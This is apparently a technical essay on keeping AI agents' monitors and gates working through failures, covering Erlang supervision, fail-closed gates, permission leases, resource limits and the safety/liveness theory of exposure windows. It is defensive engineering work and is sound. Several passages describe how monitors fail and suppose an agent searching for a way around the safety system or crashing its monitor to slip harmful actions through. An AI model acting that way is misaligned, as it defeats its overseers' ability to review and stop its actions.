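Armstrong's thesis describes a fault-tolerant system as a hierarchy of tasks. If the system can't perform its main task, it tries a simpler one, and as things get worse it puts protecting itself from damage ahead of offering full service. For an agent's oversight, the main task might be a full review of every command. If that fails, the gate could allow only a short fixed list of harmless commands, and if that fails too, refuse everything. A standard OTP supervisor restarts the same child or gives up, so the designer has to build the simpler levels. The last level should contain almost no software that could fail, and could be a firewall rule that blocks the sandbox by default.

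The agent's restart type is part of the same decision. A `temporary` session does not come back after the supervisor stops it, even under `rest_for_one`, so the first monitor crash would end the agent's work until a person or another program started it again. That is too strict for an agent that tidies documents, but it may be right for one that can move money.

### What the tree does not protect against

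All the processes in a tree normally run in one virtual machine, the program that executes Erlang code. Armstrong admits that their isolation is only approximate, because they share the processor and memory, and a process that uses too much of either can harm the others. An agent session may hold a long transcript and large tool outputs. If it uses up the memory, the virtual machine can crash, which also stops the monitor and all the supervisors. Running the session in a separate virtual machine, with a memory limit that the operating system enforces, removes this risk.

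Erlang's isolation protects better against mistakes than against deliberate attacks. Armstrong bases security on process identifiers that nobody can guess, because code can't interact with a process without knowing its identifier. Registering a process under a public name is convenient but gives up some of that protection. Code written by an agent therefore shouldn't run in the same virtual machine as the agent's monitor.

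Supervision can work across separate virtual machines connected as nodes, but connected nodes trust each other. Erlang/OTP's *Distributed Erlang System* explains that nodes identify themselves with a shared secret called a cookie, which protects against accidental connections but not against attackers. Traffic between nodes is unencrypted by default, and a node that joins one member of a group also tries to connect to the others. According to the manual, an attacker may gain complete access to one node and, through it, to the whole cluster. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *Distribution Protocol and EPMD* calls it essential to keep malicious users away from the protocol. The agent's host should therefore not be a node in the monitor's cluster. The two can communicate through a narrow interface that carries only requests and verdicts.

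A supervision tree can't survive the failure of its host. If the operating system kills the virtual machine, no supervisor can run its shutdown steps, and the logger doesn't have its usual five seconds to write out its last records. If the log has to survive, the logger must store each record on another machine as it arrives.

### Restarting from outside

Erlang comes with a program called heart that runs beside the virtual machine as a separate operating-system process. According to Erlang/OTP's *heart*, the virtual machine sends it regular heartbeats, and if none arrives for 60 seconds, heart can kill the virtual machine and run a command that starts it again. Operators can shorten this timeout to just over ten seconds. They have to supply the restart command themselves, or heart will only print a warning and not restart the virtual machine.

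With the default settings, a monitor in a hung virtual machine could stop working for a minute before anything responds. An operator can add a test that must pass before each heartbeat, such as a trial action that the monitor should block.

Restarting the virtual machine clears the supervisors' restart counts. If a fault returns at every start, the tree can shut down and restart indefinitely unless something outside the virtual machine counts the restarts. Heart skips the crash dump, a file describing the state of the virtual machine at the crash, unless the operator asks for it. Skipping the dump speeds up the restart but loses evidence that an investigator might want after an agent has disrupted its own monitoring.

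Heart runs on the same host as the virtual machine, so it stops when the host does. Armstrong argues that a system needs two computers to survive the failure of a whole computer, with the second monitoring the first and correcting the error. Erlang's supervisors follow the same pattern with pairs of processes instead of pairs of machines. The runtime also reports the failure of a remote machine as if the process on it had crashed, so the same recovery code handles both.

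A second computer protects against hardware failures and against a full disk or exhausted memory on the first, but not against bugs. When Armstrong announced the thesis on an Erlang mailing list, he wrote that copying faulty software does not help at all. A command that crashes one monitor will also crash an identical monitor on another machine. The second computer also can't distinguish a failed host from a broken network. If the agent's host loses contact with the monitor's machine, the gate should refuse actions until contact returns, whether the machine or the network failed.

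### Supervisors in current agent systems

Several agent systems from 2026 borrow from Erlang. Most of them supervise the agent, and the aim is to keep it working.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system for long-running agents. The system is written in Gleam, a language that runs on Erlang's virtual machine, and nearly all its specialist agents are `permanent` children. The supervisors keep the agents running, and during a 23-day trial with one user they handled 714 timeouts of calls to language models and several agent crashes without anyone stepping in. Springdrift also has safety gates, including one that scores each tool call before it takes effect, but these run as steps in the agent's own cycle. If the process that runs the cycle crashes, the checks stop too. That is safe as long as no action can go ahead without the cycle, but it leaves no independent component to detect what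 has gone wrong.

OpenAI's Symphony is written in Elixir, which runs on the same virtual machine as Erlang. It is an orchestrator, a program that starts and manages agents' runs, so it too supervises agents.

*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python system for homes and factories in which a language model writes the agents' code. A supervisor restarts a crashed agent on its own, with its saved state. The system differs from Erlang in two ways. After repeated crashes, the supervisor keeps trying but waits longer before each restart, up to an hour. Kasnesis and colleagues reason that most outages end eventually, and that an agent the supervisor gave up on would stay down until someone noticed. The system also doesn't restart code that fails to compile, because it would fail again, and reports it to the user instead.

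The delays make sense for an agent that counts visitors. A monitor on the same schedule could be down for an hour at a time, which is tolerable only if a gate that fails closed blocks the agent's actions in the meantime. The rule about compiling suits a monitor better, because it separates one obvious kind of deterministic fault from faults that a restart might fix.

Wactorz also uses a language model to repair code that keeps failing. In the demonstration, the user asks for an agent that divides by zero once its count reaches ten. The agent fails three times in four seconds, the model rewrites the code, and the count continues without the division. Kasnesis and colleagues comment that a repair restores "liveness, not intent", since the user had asked for the division. The same kind of repair could be harmful in a monitor, because if a check kept crashing, a repair meant only to get the code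 running might remove it. Kasnesis and colleagues report a single run of one scenario. All agents within one Wactorz process also have the same privileges, so a monitor placed among them would have no protection from the others.

Copying supervisors into other languages creates new problems. Uwejan and Dogdu examined their own framework and three others, all written in Rust, and found 24 kinds of defect. Eight came from giving up Erlang's rule that a supervisor finishes one event before it starts the next. In one, a child that kept crashing escaped the restart limit because the supervisor treated its crashes as deliberate stops. In another, a supervisor that had been forced to stop left its children running. This is one of the worst defects an agent's supervisor could have, because the agent's session would continue unsupervised. Uwejan and Dogdu fixed all 24 in their own framework and wrote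 tests that fail when the fixes are removed.

*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) applies restarts to a language model's context, the text it works from. A model can become confused by its own earlier mistakes or by misleading text it has read, and asking it to reflect within the same conversation is unreliable. Zhu's design starts a new instance from the last approved checkpoint, gives it evidence of the error and narrows the task. This matches Erlang's return to a known state, and it would suit a monitor that relies on a language model. It works only if the checkpoint leaves out whatever confused the old instance, which reloading the whole conversation would bring back.

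Of these systems, Zhu's gives the most attention to keeping oversight working. After repeated failures, for example three within a set time, it stops the restarts and passes the problem up, eventually to a person. Agents hold leases on their permissions, and a missed heartbeat ends the lease, so an agent that loses contact with the system also loses its authority to act. The stop switch has its own copy of the active leases and works even when the log and the other stores are down. These protections depend on every action passing through the check, and Zhu notes that a shared credential or a tool that bypasses the check would break the guarantee. So far, the system is a prototype tested on small samples.

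## How prevention keeps oversight in force

The leases and the stop switch in Zhu's design are preventive because they limit what an agent can do while its monitor is down, however long the restart takes. Engineers of chemical plants and other hazardous machinery have built systems this way for decades, in a field called functional safety. Its general standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 is the version for process industries such as oil refining.

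An industrial plant normally has a control system, which keeps temperatures and pressures where the operators want them, and a separate safety system, which shuts the process down when a reading crosses a limit. Because they are separate, a fault that drives the pressure up doesn't also disable the shutdown. Designers also try to make equipment go to its safe state when it loses power or its signal. A fuel valve, for example, may need electric power to stay open against a spring. If the power fails or a cable breaks, the spring closes the valve, and no other component has to detect the fault or send a command. Nuclear plants follow the same principles, and the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has criteria for both the failure modes of protection systems and their separation from control systems.

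In an agent deployment, the model and harness correspond to the control system, while the monitor, gate and stop mechanism correspond to the safety system. The analogy is imperfect because an agent, unlike a boiler, may search for a way around the safety system.

### A separate machine with its own credentials

A monitor on its own physical or virtual machine survives most of what can go wrong on the agent's machine, such as a full disk or a mistaken deletion. Its credentials have to be separate too, because a separate machine protects against very little if the agent holds a key that can administer it. According to *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026), the monitored process should have no authority to change the monitor's policy, configuration, credentials, stored evidence or running state. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from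 security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, applies the same rule to logging systems and stop mechanisms.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually strict version. It puts the agent in one virtual machine and the agent's control infrastructure in another. The hardware protects each machine's memory from the other machine and from the host's operating system. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own, only one virtual device for network traffic and one for files. The control machine serves both devices, so it can check and record every request.

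The system is designed to keep the network and file rules in force even if an agent takes over its entire machine, including the operating-system kernel. The agent still can't read the credentials or alter the log. If the control machine is compromised, the rules no longer hold, but an outside append-only ledger makes changes to earlier log entries detectable. On a development board that approximates the intended hardware, network throughput was 51–70% lower than with both parts in one virtual machine, while file performance fell by less than 15%. Most users would probably accept the slowdown, since a coding agent spends much of its time waiting for the model.

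Keeping credentials on the monitor's side also helps when the separation is incomplete. Like the credential proxy in Anthropic's hosted service, a broker in *aiAuthZ* (2026) keeps the keys to outside services away from the agent. The broker adds them to a request only after the gate approves that request. An agent that finds an unguarded network route would still lack the keys to use those services.

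The connection between separate machines is still a point of failure, and two virtual machines on one host still share its processor. Abdollahi and colleagues do not guarantee protection against denial of service, and in their design the host can delay or suspend either machine. In its guidance on digital control systems, the NRC warns that shared networks, controllers and power supplies can reduce the independence of systems that a plant's safety report describes as separate.

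### Limits on the agent and reserves for the monitor

Many operators will run the agent and the monitor on one host because it is cheaper and simpler. They then have to keep the agent from using up resources the monitor needs. Linux offers control groups for this, which are sets of processes whose use of memory, processor time and other resources the kernel tracks and limits. *Control Group v2*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a limit on the number of processes in a group. When the agent's group reaches its limit, the agent can't start more processes, but a monitor outside that group still can.

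Memory is harder to limit well because agents use it in bursts. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured a coding agent on 144 programming tasks with no limits in place. The agent's own program used a steady amount of memory, about 185 MB, but the commands it ran, especially test suites, caused spikes lasting one to two seconds. In the most extreme task, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. A limit near the peak leaves over 90% of the allowed memory unused most of the time. If the limit is near the average, the kernel kills processes during a spike, and the agent may lose all the context it has built up.

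A generous limit wastes memory and a tight one interrupts the agent's work, but both protect the monitor, so this dilemma is less serious for oversight. Zheng and colleagues suggest giving each tool call its own control group and having the agent declare in advance what it expects to need, which should keep many sessions from being interrupted. The declaration can only be a hint, though, and the agent as a whole still needs a hard limit that it can't raise.

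The kernel has to enforce the memory limit itself. Zheng and colleagues saw memory use change by as much as 3 GB in a second, so the host could run out of memory between checks by a watchdog that runs every five seconds.

Limits on agents protect the monitor only if they add up to less than the host has. On a host with 16 GB of memory, three agents limited to 4 GB each leave 4 GB for the monitor, the logger and the operating system. A fourth agent with the same limit could leave them nothing. A reservation prevents this by setting resources aside before any agent gets a share. Kubernetes is a widely used system that runs containers across many machines. Its manual page *Reserve Compute Resources for System Daemons* gives an example that reserves a tenth of a processor, 100 MiB of memory, 1 GiB of disk and 1,000 process IDs for the software that manages the containers. A monitor that runs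 a language model would need a much larger reservation.

Reserving processor time for a program doesn't have to leave the processor idle. The manual of OKD, a version of Kubernetes, gives the example of a four-core machine that reserves half a core for system services. The services get about half a core when the machine is busy, and other programs share the remaining 3.5. At other times, both can use spare capacity. But the manual also warns that if the operator enforces the reservation as a limit on the services, the kernel may kill an essential service that exceeds it. An operator who reserves 500 MB of memory to keep a monitor from crashing, and enforces that limit, could therefore cause a crash if the monitor needs 800 MB to read a long transcript.

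Even with resource limits, a crash of the shared kernel stops everything on the host. Limits on the host also don't cover resources elsewhere. For example, if the monitor and the agent call a language model through the same account, the agent's ordinary use may exhaust the account's quota, so the monitor should have its own quota.

### A gate on the only path

Separation and resource limits keep a monitor running, but they don't make the agent's actions pass through it. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, distinguish between a check that the agent's software calls and a check on the only path to the action. A bug, a new tool or the agent itself can leave out the call to the first kind. With the second kind, the only network route and the only credentials are behind the check, so an action that bypasses it can't take effect.

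*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives two conditions under which a gate guarantees that its policy is enforced. Complete mediation means the gate intercepts every relevant action before it has an external effect. Faithful observation means the facts the gate receives are true. If a request names one file and the tool then changes another, the gate can apply its rules correctly and still approve the wrong action.

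To prevent an action, the check also has to run before it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) distinguishes denial before an action from denial after it, when the tool has already run and the gate only withholds the result from the agent. Withholding the result can keep a secret out of the agent's context, but it can't restore a deleted database. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an organisation using another company's agent service may get only the logs and have no way to intercept actions. It can then detect violations but not prevent them.

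Complete mediation is hard to maintain as a deployment changes, since each new tool or service may open another path to an action. Dobrin and Chmiel place four checks along the route to an action, and the software build fails if any of them is missing. A background program also looks for actions that took effect without passing the expected checks. It finds a gap only after an action has gone through, but this is still much better than discovering the gap from the damage.

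A gate that every action must pass through prevents unchecked actions, but it can still approve actions it should reject. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a gate for robots directed by language models. In tests, the gate approved a robot's request to return to base. The designers had intended to allow this only when the battery was low, but had left that condition out of the policy. After they added it, the gate rejected the same request.

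### When the check gives no answer

Failing closed means blocking action when the gate gets no verdict. Dobrin and Chmiel apply this rule to single requests and to the whole agent. The gate blocks a request if the checking process is unreachable or returns an error, an unreadable reply or an invalid signature. The agent must not start without a working checking process, and must stop acting if it loses contact for longer than a set time. The `rest_for_one` supervision tree creates the same dependency, since the session can't outlast its monitor. Dobrin and Chmiel used a model checker, a program that works through every case within set bounds, to verify that the production code's decision function fails closed. The result doesn't cover how the function is connected to the rest of the system.

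One well-documented guard failed in its wiring. *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* (2026) is a developer's account of a script that scanned each change to their code for passwords and confidential names. Git, the program that keeps the code's history, ran the script before recording a change (a commit) and would cancel the commit if the script reported failure.

1. The script called a helper program to load the list of forbidden patterns.
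2. The helper needed an add-on library, which was missing from at least one of the three versions of Python on the machine.
3. When the helper ran without the library, it printed an error and produced no list.
4. The script treated the missing list as an empty one. It found no matches and reported success, and Git recorded the change.

Nobody saw the error message at the time. The guard worked in ordinary sessions because the everyday version of Python had the library, and only a later audit showed how long the protection had been unreliable. Git's fail-closed rule never took effect because the script reported failure as success. A supervisor that restarts crashed processes wouldn't have helped either, because each run started afresh and ended normally.

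The repaired script checks whether the helper succeeded, requires a marker at the end of the list and rejects an empty list. The developer later found a similar fault in the same script. An invalid entry in the list of permitted exceptions made a filter fail, and the script treated the filter's empty output as if every match were permitted. Both faults came from treating missing output as a sign that nothing was wrong. A safe gate needs explicit confirmation that the check ran to the end and found nothing.

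The developer also wrote a health check for the guard. The check runs at installation and at the start of each working day, and tests whether the policy is valid, whether the installed scanner matches its source and whether Git will call the scanner. This is one person's account of one tool, so it can't establish how common such faults are, though the developer reports finding some version of the first fault in nearly every similar script they had inspected.

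Records should distinguish actions blocked because a check broke from actions the check refused. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* adds an "unevaluated" state for actions on which the check reached no verdict. Without this state, if a monitor is down all morning and the gate blocks all unchecked actions, the records look as if the monitor found hundreds of violations.

Failing closed doesn't help when the checker returns a wrong but well-formed answer. *Governed MCP* (2026), which uses a language model to judge tool calls, refuses every call while the model is unavailable. It relies on a calibration test at startup and a separate set of rules to handle a model that runs but gives bad probabilities.

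### Authority that expires

A gate controls whether an action may start. It has less control over what it has already allowed, such as a script that runs for an hour or a key that works until someone cancels it. Cancelling requires a message, which may not get through if the monitor has crashed or the network is down. A lease avoids this problem because it expires at a set time without needing a message.

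Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 to keep copies of files consistent across computers, and work on agents' permissions such as *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) cites their paper. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, states the rule for agents formally. An attestation is cryptographic evidence that the enforcing software and its policy are the expected ones, and an epoch is the period for which one attestation is valid. If t is the current time, t_last the time of the last attestation and E the length of the epoch, then

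t − t_last > E ⟹ deny every action

The rule says nothing about why the attestation is late. A crash, a broken cable and deliberate interference all have the same result.

The same rule works with a monitor that renews an agent's authority. Suppose the lease lasts 30 seconds, the monitor renews it every ten seconds, and the gate allows routine commands for as long as the lease is valid. The monitor renews the lease at second 0 and crashes at second 4. The outcome depends on how long the monitor is down:

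| Monitor down for | Agent acts without a monitor for | Gate refuses actions for |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 0 seconds |
| 26 seconds | 26 seconds | 0 seconds |
| 2 minutes | 26 seconds | 94 seconds |
| 1 hour | 26 seconds | 59 minutes 34 seconds |

The lease caps the exposure window for routine commands at 26 seconds here. The cap can range from 20 seconds, if the monitor crashes just before a renewal is due, to 30 seconds, if it crashes immediately after one. A restart that takes less than 20 seconds therefore never interrupts the agent.

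With a lease of L seconds and a renewal every r seconds, the agent can work through any outage shorter than L − r. In a longer outage, it can run unmonitored for at least L − r seconds. A shorter lease reduces this unmonitored time but stops the agent more often. With a five-second lease and a renewal every two seconds, any restart that takes longer than five seconds stops the agent. Even five seconds may be too long, depending on how quickly the agent could do harm. For irreversible actions, the gate should request a fresh verdict each time instead of relying on the lease.

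The gate has to time the lease with a clock that the agent can't set. The monitor should be able to renew the lease only after it has correctly blocked a test action. A running script also has to lose its access when the lease ends, so any keys it holds must expire by then.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) applies that last condition to credentials. An agent gets extra permissions only on a lease, and riskier permissions have shorter leases, with a maximum of 60 minutes for reading and 20 minutes for writing. The issuer withdraws the permissions at expiry without needing the agent's cooperation. This keeps an agent from accumulating permissions over a long task. The leases are much too long to cover a monitor's failure, since an agent can do a great deal of damage with 20 minutes of write access. A deployment might therefore need both kinds of lease.

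A lease also delays policy changes. In Sharma's hospital example, agents make 500,000 dosage recommendations an hour under a 60-second epoch. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose just after an epoch starts, up to 8,194 recommendations may follow the old rule, or about 4,028 with a 30-second epoch. Sharma's design allows an emergency reset mid-epoch, but requires a signature and limits how often resets can happen, because repeated resets could stop the agents. So far the evidence for the design is a model check of 324 states with a single agent. Sharma has not yet measured it on real hardware.

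### What failing closed costs

If a gate stays closed while the monitor is down, the agent's work stops, and an outsider could cause such an outage on purpose. Sharma concedes that someone who keeps agents cut off from the attestation service can halt every agent in the affected area. Dobrin and Chmiel accept a similar drawback and leave the operator to deal with such outages.

The objection is fair, but the same interference with a gate that fails open would remove the oversight and leave the agent running. An hour's stoppage is a nuisance for a coding agent but expensive for a company whose customer service depends on agents, and the expense puts pressure on the operator to relax the rule. The commit guard's developer treats false alarms as a security problem because a guard that keeps blocking legitimate work tempts people to bypass it.

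Redundancy reduces the number of stoppages if the spare gate does the same job as the first. If a gate is available 99.9% of the time and an identical gate on another machine can take over, at least one of them is available 99.9999% of the time, assuming they fail independently. *AuthGuard-R* also uses two gates, but one checks whether the operator authorised the action and the other checks whether it is physically safe, and the robot moves only if the action passes both. Using both checks catches more bad actions but lowers availability, to about 99.8% if each gate is available 99.9% of the time. An operator who wants both checks and high availability needs a spare for each gate.

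The connections also need redundancy. Sharma recommends several routes to the attestation service and backup sites in other regions, but admits that these only reduce the risk.

A harder objection is that stopping can itself be dangerous. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that anyone may press an escalator's stop button, though a sudden halt can injure the people on it. A process plant has to be shut down in sequence. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot control layer that fails closed by default, and acknowledges that this may cause failures in time-critical work. A robot arm that freezes while holding a heavy part over someone is not in a safe state. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but, as Perez notes, it doesn't define that state.

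Chepuri and Srivastava propose a small set of emergency actions that the operator approves in advance. Ordinary actions fail closed, but the robot may still stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions on when each emergency action may run. These conditions matter because, without the battery condition in the return-to-base test, the robot could use an exception at any time. Emergency actions should also do little harm if an agent triggers them without good reason, since a failed monitor can't check whether the emergency is real.

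For a software agent, the set might include cancelling an unfinished database transaction, releasing file locks, saving work in progress and alerting a person. None of these needs a language model, so a small program outside the agent can carry them out.

Hospitals are a harder case. Sharma argues that in safety-critical settings, halting an agent is always better than letting it act on an outdated policy. That is convincing for dosage recommendations, because a doctor can prescribe without them, but much less so for an agent that watches patients' readings and calls a nurse, because halting it could mean that nobody is alerted. The fallback for that agent should be a simple alarm with fixed thresholds that runs all the time. If no such fallback exists and no person can take over, halting may be the more dangerous choice, and the hospital should probably not depend on the agent for that job.

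### Recovery for the preventive parts

Gates, lease services and credential brokers can crash too. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* calls for redundancy and watchdogs for the control layer, and notes that badly written recovery logic can retry forever. When a gate fails closed, the agent stays idle until the monitor is repaired, so fast restarts are still valuable. They also make it easier for an operator to keep the fail-closed rule.

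A restart must not let commands bypass the authorisation check. Chepuri and Srivastava warn against a robot controller that carries out the model's raw commands when the authorisation program has crashed. They want the startup and watchdog settings to ensure that commands can reach the motors only through that program.

In *Governed MCP*, the agent and the check use the same model engine, so the gate has to restore the agent's context after each check. If that fails because there is too little memory, the gate treats the session as compromised and ends it. This loses the agent's conversation but keeps the audit log valid, which is the right priority for oversight.

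Recovery can also undo prevention. *AuthGuard-R* keeps a registry of missions, which are the signed sets of permissions under which a robot works, and marks each mission as used when it is complete. If an operator restores the registry from an older snapshot, a used mission may become valid again and the robot could repeat it. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore require stable storage, counters that only go up, or a trusted copy of the registry's state elsewhere. The rewind step in Brown and Patterson's undo system would cause this problem. An operator who wants undo for an agent's work should exclude the gate's registry, the list of cancelled credentials and the log from the snapshot.

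## What theory says restarting can and cannot guarantee

Recovery and prevention offer different kinds of guarantee, which computer scientists have had names for since the 1970s. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. For example, it is a safety property that a program never finishes with a wrong answer, and a liveness property that it always finishes.

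Oversight of an agent needs both a safety property, that no command takes effect before the monitor has approved it, and a liveness property, that every command eventually gets a verdict. If the monitor dies behind a gate that fails closed, the safety property still holds but the liveness property does not. A monitor that reviews each command an hour after it has run satisfies the liveness property but violates the safety property.

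### Why a restart can't repair a broken safety property

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the two ideas exact definitions. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state for ever) and a property P as the set of runs that satisfy it. Write σ for a complete run, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite beginning of a run and β for any continuation. Then:

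- P is a safety property if, for every σ that violates P, there is an i such that σᵢβ violates P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ satisfies P.

A system violates a safety property at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. However, the system can still satisfy a liveness property after any finite stretch of bad behaviour.

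In these terms, a restart changes β. It adds states to the end of the run but can't remove any from the beginning. Suppose a monitor crashes at second 3, its gate fails open and lets a payment through at second 5, and a new monitor is running at second 9. The new monitor can still find the payment in the log and review it, so every command can still get a verdict. But no restart can undo the fact that the payment went out without approval.

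Whether undo helps depends on which property the operator wants. If the customer table must never be missing, an agent that deletes it has broken the rule, and restoring the table doesn't change that. Restoring a snapshot does satisfy the weaker rule that a missing table must eventually come back, which is a liveness property. That rule may be enough for a test database. No similar rule can be met for a leaked password, because nobody can make the recipients forget it.

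"Eventually" also has no deadline, so a monitor that comes back after a year satisfies the liveness property. "The monitor comes back within six seconds" is a safety property, because once the six seconds have passed without the monitor coming back, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The fast repair that recovery-oriented computing aimed for is therefore harder to guarantee than eventual repair, because it requires limits on how long detection and restarting can take.

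Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so a designer can split any requirement on the control infrastructure into these two parts and ask which mechanism provides each. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider worked out exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* summarise the result: a mechanism that gets control at every relevant event, can block the event and is protected against tampering can enforce only safety properties. A gate can stop an unapproved command, but bringing back a crashed monitor takes a supervisor or some other means of recovery. There are also safety properties a gate can't enforce, such as the six-second deadline, because it can't stop time from passing.

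The newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, because it never does anything bad. Failing closed relies on this logic, which works for rules about what an agent does but not for rules about the agent's surroundings. This is why the robots discussed earlier need emergency actions and why restart-based control of physical systems needs its own analysis.

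Gärtner, in *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments*, uses the two kinds of property to sort fault-tolerant systems into four forms:

| Form | Safety after a fault | Liveness after a fault | Example in oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Kept | Kept | The gate holds commands until a new monitor reviews them |
| Fail-safe | Kept | Lost | The gate refuses everything and the monitor stays down |
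| Nonmasking | Lost | Kept | The gate lets commands through until a new monitor is running |
| None | Lost | Lost | The gate lets commands through and the monitor stays down |

A restart alone gives the nonmasking form, and a gate that fails closed gives only the fail-safe form. Combining them gives the masking form but adds a delay.

### The exposure window in numbers

Suppose a monitor fails once a day. The system takes five seconds to detect the failure and one second to restart the monitor, so the monitor is down for six of the day's 86,400 seconds and available 99.993% of the time. If the agent takes two actions a second and the gate fails open, 2 × 6 = 12 actions go unreviewed at each failure. If the gate fails closed, no actions go unreviewed, but the agent loses six seconds of work.

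Other detection and restart times give these results:

| Detection | Restart | Availability | Unreviewed actions per failure, failing open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 second | 99.993% | 12 |
| 5 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 99.994% | about 10 |
| 1 second | 1 second | 99.998% | 4 |
| 60 seconds | 1 second | 99.93% | 122 |

Making the restart ten times faster hardly shortens the window, because most of it is detection time. The last row uses the default timeout of Erlang's heart program.

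If outages and harmful actions are unrelated, only one harmful action in 14,400 goes unreviewed. An agent that attempts one harmful action a day, at a random moment, would get one past the monitor about every 39 years. With 10,000 such agents, each with its own monitor, this would happen about twice every three days, so a large operator can't ignore the gap even under this favourable assumption.

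### When the outage and the harm come together

The calculation changes if the harmful behaviour itself brings the monitor down. Let u be the share of time for which the monitor is down for unrelated reasons, here 0.007%. Let c be the share of harmful actions that come with an outage of their own making. If the gate fails open, then

share of harmful actions unreviewed = c + (1 − c) × u

For an agent that attempts one harmful action a day, the formula gives:

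| Harmful actions that cause an outage (c) | Harmful actions unreviewed | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.007% | 99.993% |
| 1% | 1% | 99.993% |
| 10% | 10% | 99.992% |
| 100% | 100% | 99.986% |

If one harmful action in a hundred causes an outage, about 145 times as many harmful actions go unreviewed as when outages are independent of them, yet availability is the same to three decimal places. If every harmful action causes an outage, the monitor reviews none of them but is still available 99.986% of the time, so an operator who looks only at uptime would notice almost nothing.

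All of this can happen without the agent intending it, but intent makes the correlation worse. Sousa, Neves and colleagues (2006) observe in *On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems* that accidental faults occur at random, so engineers can study the environment and estimate how many to expect. An adversary can choose when faults occur, so past failure rates are a poor guide in that case.

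The share of harmful actions that arrive while the monitor is working is a more useful figure than availability. An operator can estimate it with test actions like those proposed earlier as health checks. Most of these tests should run when the host is short of memory or the agent is doing heavy work, since tests at quiet moments mainly confirm the availability figure.

Spare monitors also help less when their failures are correlated. If two monitors each fail independently once a day for six seconds, both are down at the same time for about 0.15 seconds a year. If one failure in ten hits both at once, they are down together for about 219 seconds a year, roughly 1,400 times as long. Castro and Liskov warn in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* that with strongly correlated failures, a group of copies may be no more reliable than a single one. They recommend giving the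 copies different administrators, locations, operating systems and, where possible, independently written software.

### Recovering before the harm is permanent

Whether a restart is fast enough depends on the harm. Recovery prevents permanent damage only if

detection time + restart time + response time < time until the harm is irreversible

The response time is the time the restored monitor needs to find the action it missed and have it stopped or reversed. Engineers in the process industries similarly require a safety system to finish its work within the process safety time, which is the time between a dangerous failure and the accident it would cause. If a reactor loses its cooling and would burst four minutes later, a shutdown that takes five minutes will not prevent the burst, however reliable it is.

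Take the same monitor, with six seconds for detection and restart, and allow four seconds for the response. The times in this table are illustrative:

| Action | Irreversible after | Is ten seconds fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Almost at once | No |
| Sending an email that the server holds for a minute | 60 seconds | Yes |
| Making a payment that the bank will cancel on request | 30 minutes | Yes |
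| Deleting files with a snapshot kept for a week | One week | Yes, except for changes since the snapshot |
| Copying data out at 10 MB a second | Gradually | Partly: 100 MB has gone |

The two email rows differ only in the server's settings. Designers can often slow down harm more easily than they can speed up recovery, for example by delaying outgoing mail or moving deleted files to a holding area that the agent can't empty. Where the harm is immediate and a delay would defeat the action's purpose, no restart is fast enough, and the gate has to get a verdict before allowing the action.

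The times on the left of the inequality have to be worst cases, and MTTR is an average. A monitor that usually recovers in six seconds but occasionally takes ten minutes has a good MTTR, but its slow recoveries would still miss the deadline for the delayed email.

### A slow monitor and a dead one look the same

Detection has no worst case in an asynchronous system, where messages can take any length of time to arrive, processes can pause for any length of time, and clocks can drift without limit. Suppose the gate has waited five seconds for a verdict. The monitor may have crashed, or its answer may be about to arrive. The gate's observations are the same in both cases, so no rule based on them can always be right. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the answer could still arrive just after the gate stops waiting.

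The best-known consequence is that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement among the processes of an asynchronous system if even one of them may crash. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved this in the 1980s, as Sousa and colleagues recount. Chandra and Toueg later showed that failure detectors make agreement possible, but these detectors need more dependable timing than the rest of the system has. Two monitors face this problem if they try to settle between themselves which is in charge. The gate's rule of one verdict per request avoids it.

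Real networks are seldom this bad, and a timeout usually gives the right answer, but choosing its length involves a trade-off. At two actions a second, the monitor gives 172,800 verdicts a day. If one in 100,000 takes longer than five seconds, a five-second timeout produces 1.7 false alarms a day, more than the one real failure. Each false alarm causes a needless restart and, if the gate fails open, another exposure window. A 20-second timeout might remove most false alarms, but each real failure would then let 42 actions through instead of 12.

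Crashing a component suspected of having failed, as in Candea and Fox's design, works only if the crash command reaches it. A gate that fails closed, or a lease that expires, limits the harm whether the monitor is slow, crashed or disconnected.

A system can also respond differently to suspicion and to proof. In *Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery*, Sousa, Bessani and colleagues designed a replicated service whose copies report on each other. If enough copies report proof of a fault, such as a message sent without the required signature, the service restarts the accused copy at once. If they report only a suspicion, such as a failure to forward messages that may be due to overload, the service schedules the restart for a time when enough other copies are running. The number of reports must exceed the number of copies that could be faulty, so that faulty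 copies can't force a healthy one to restart.

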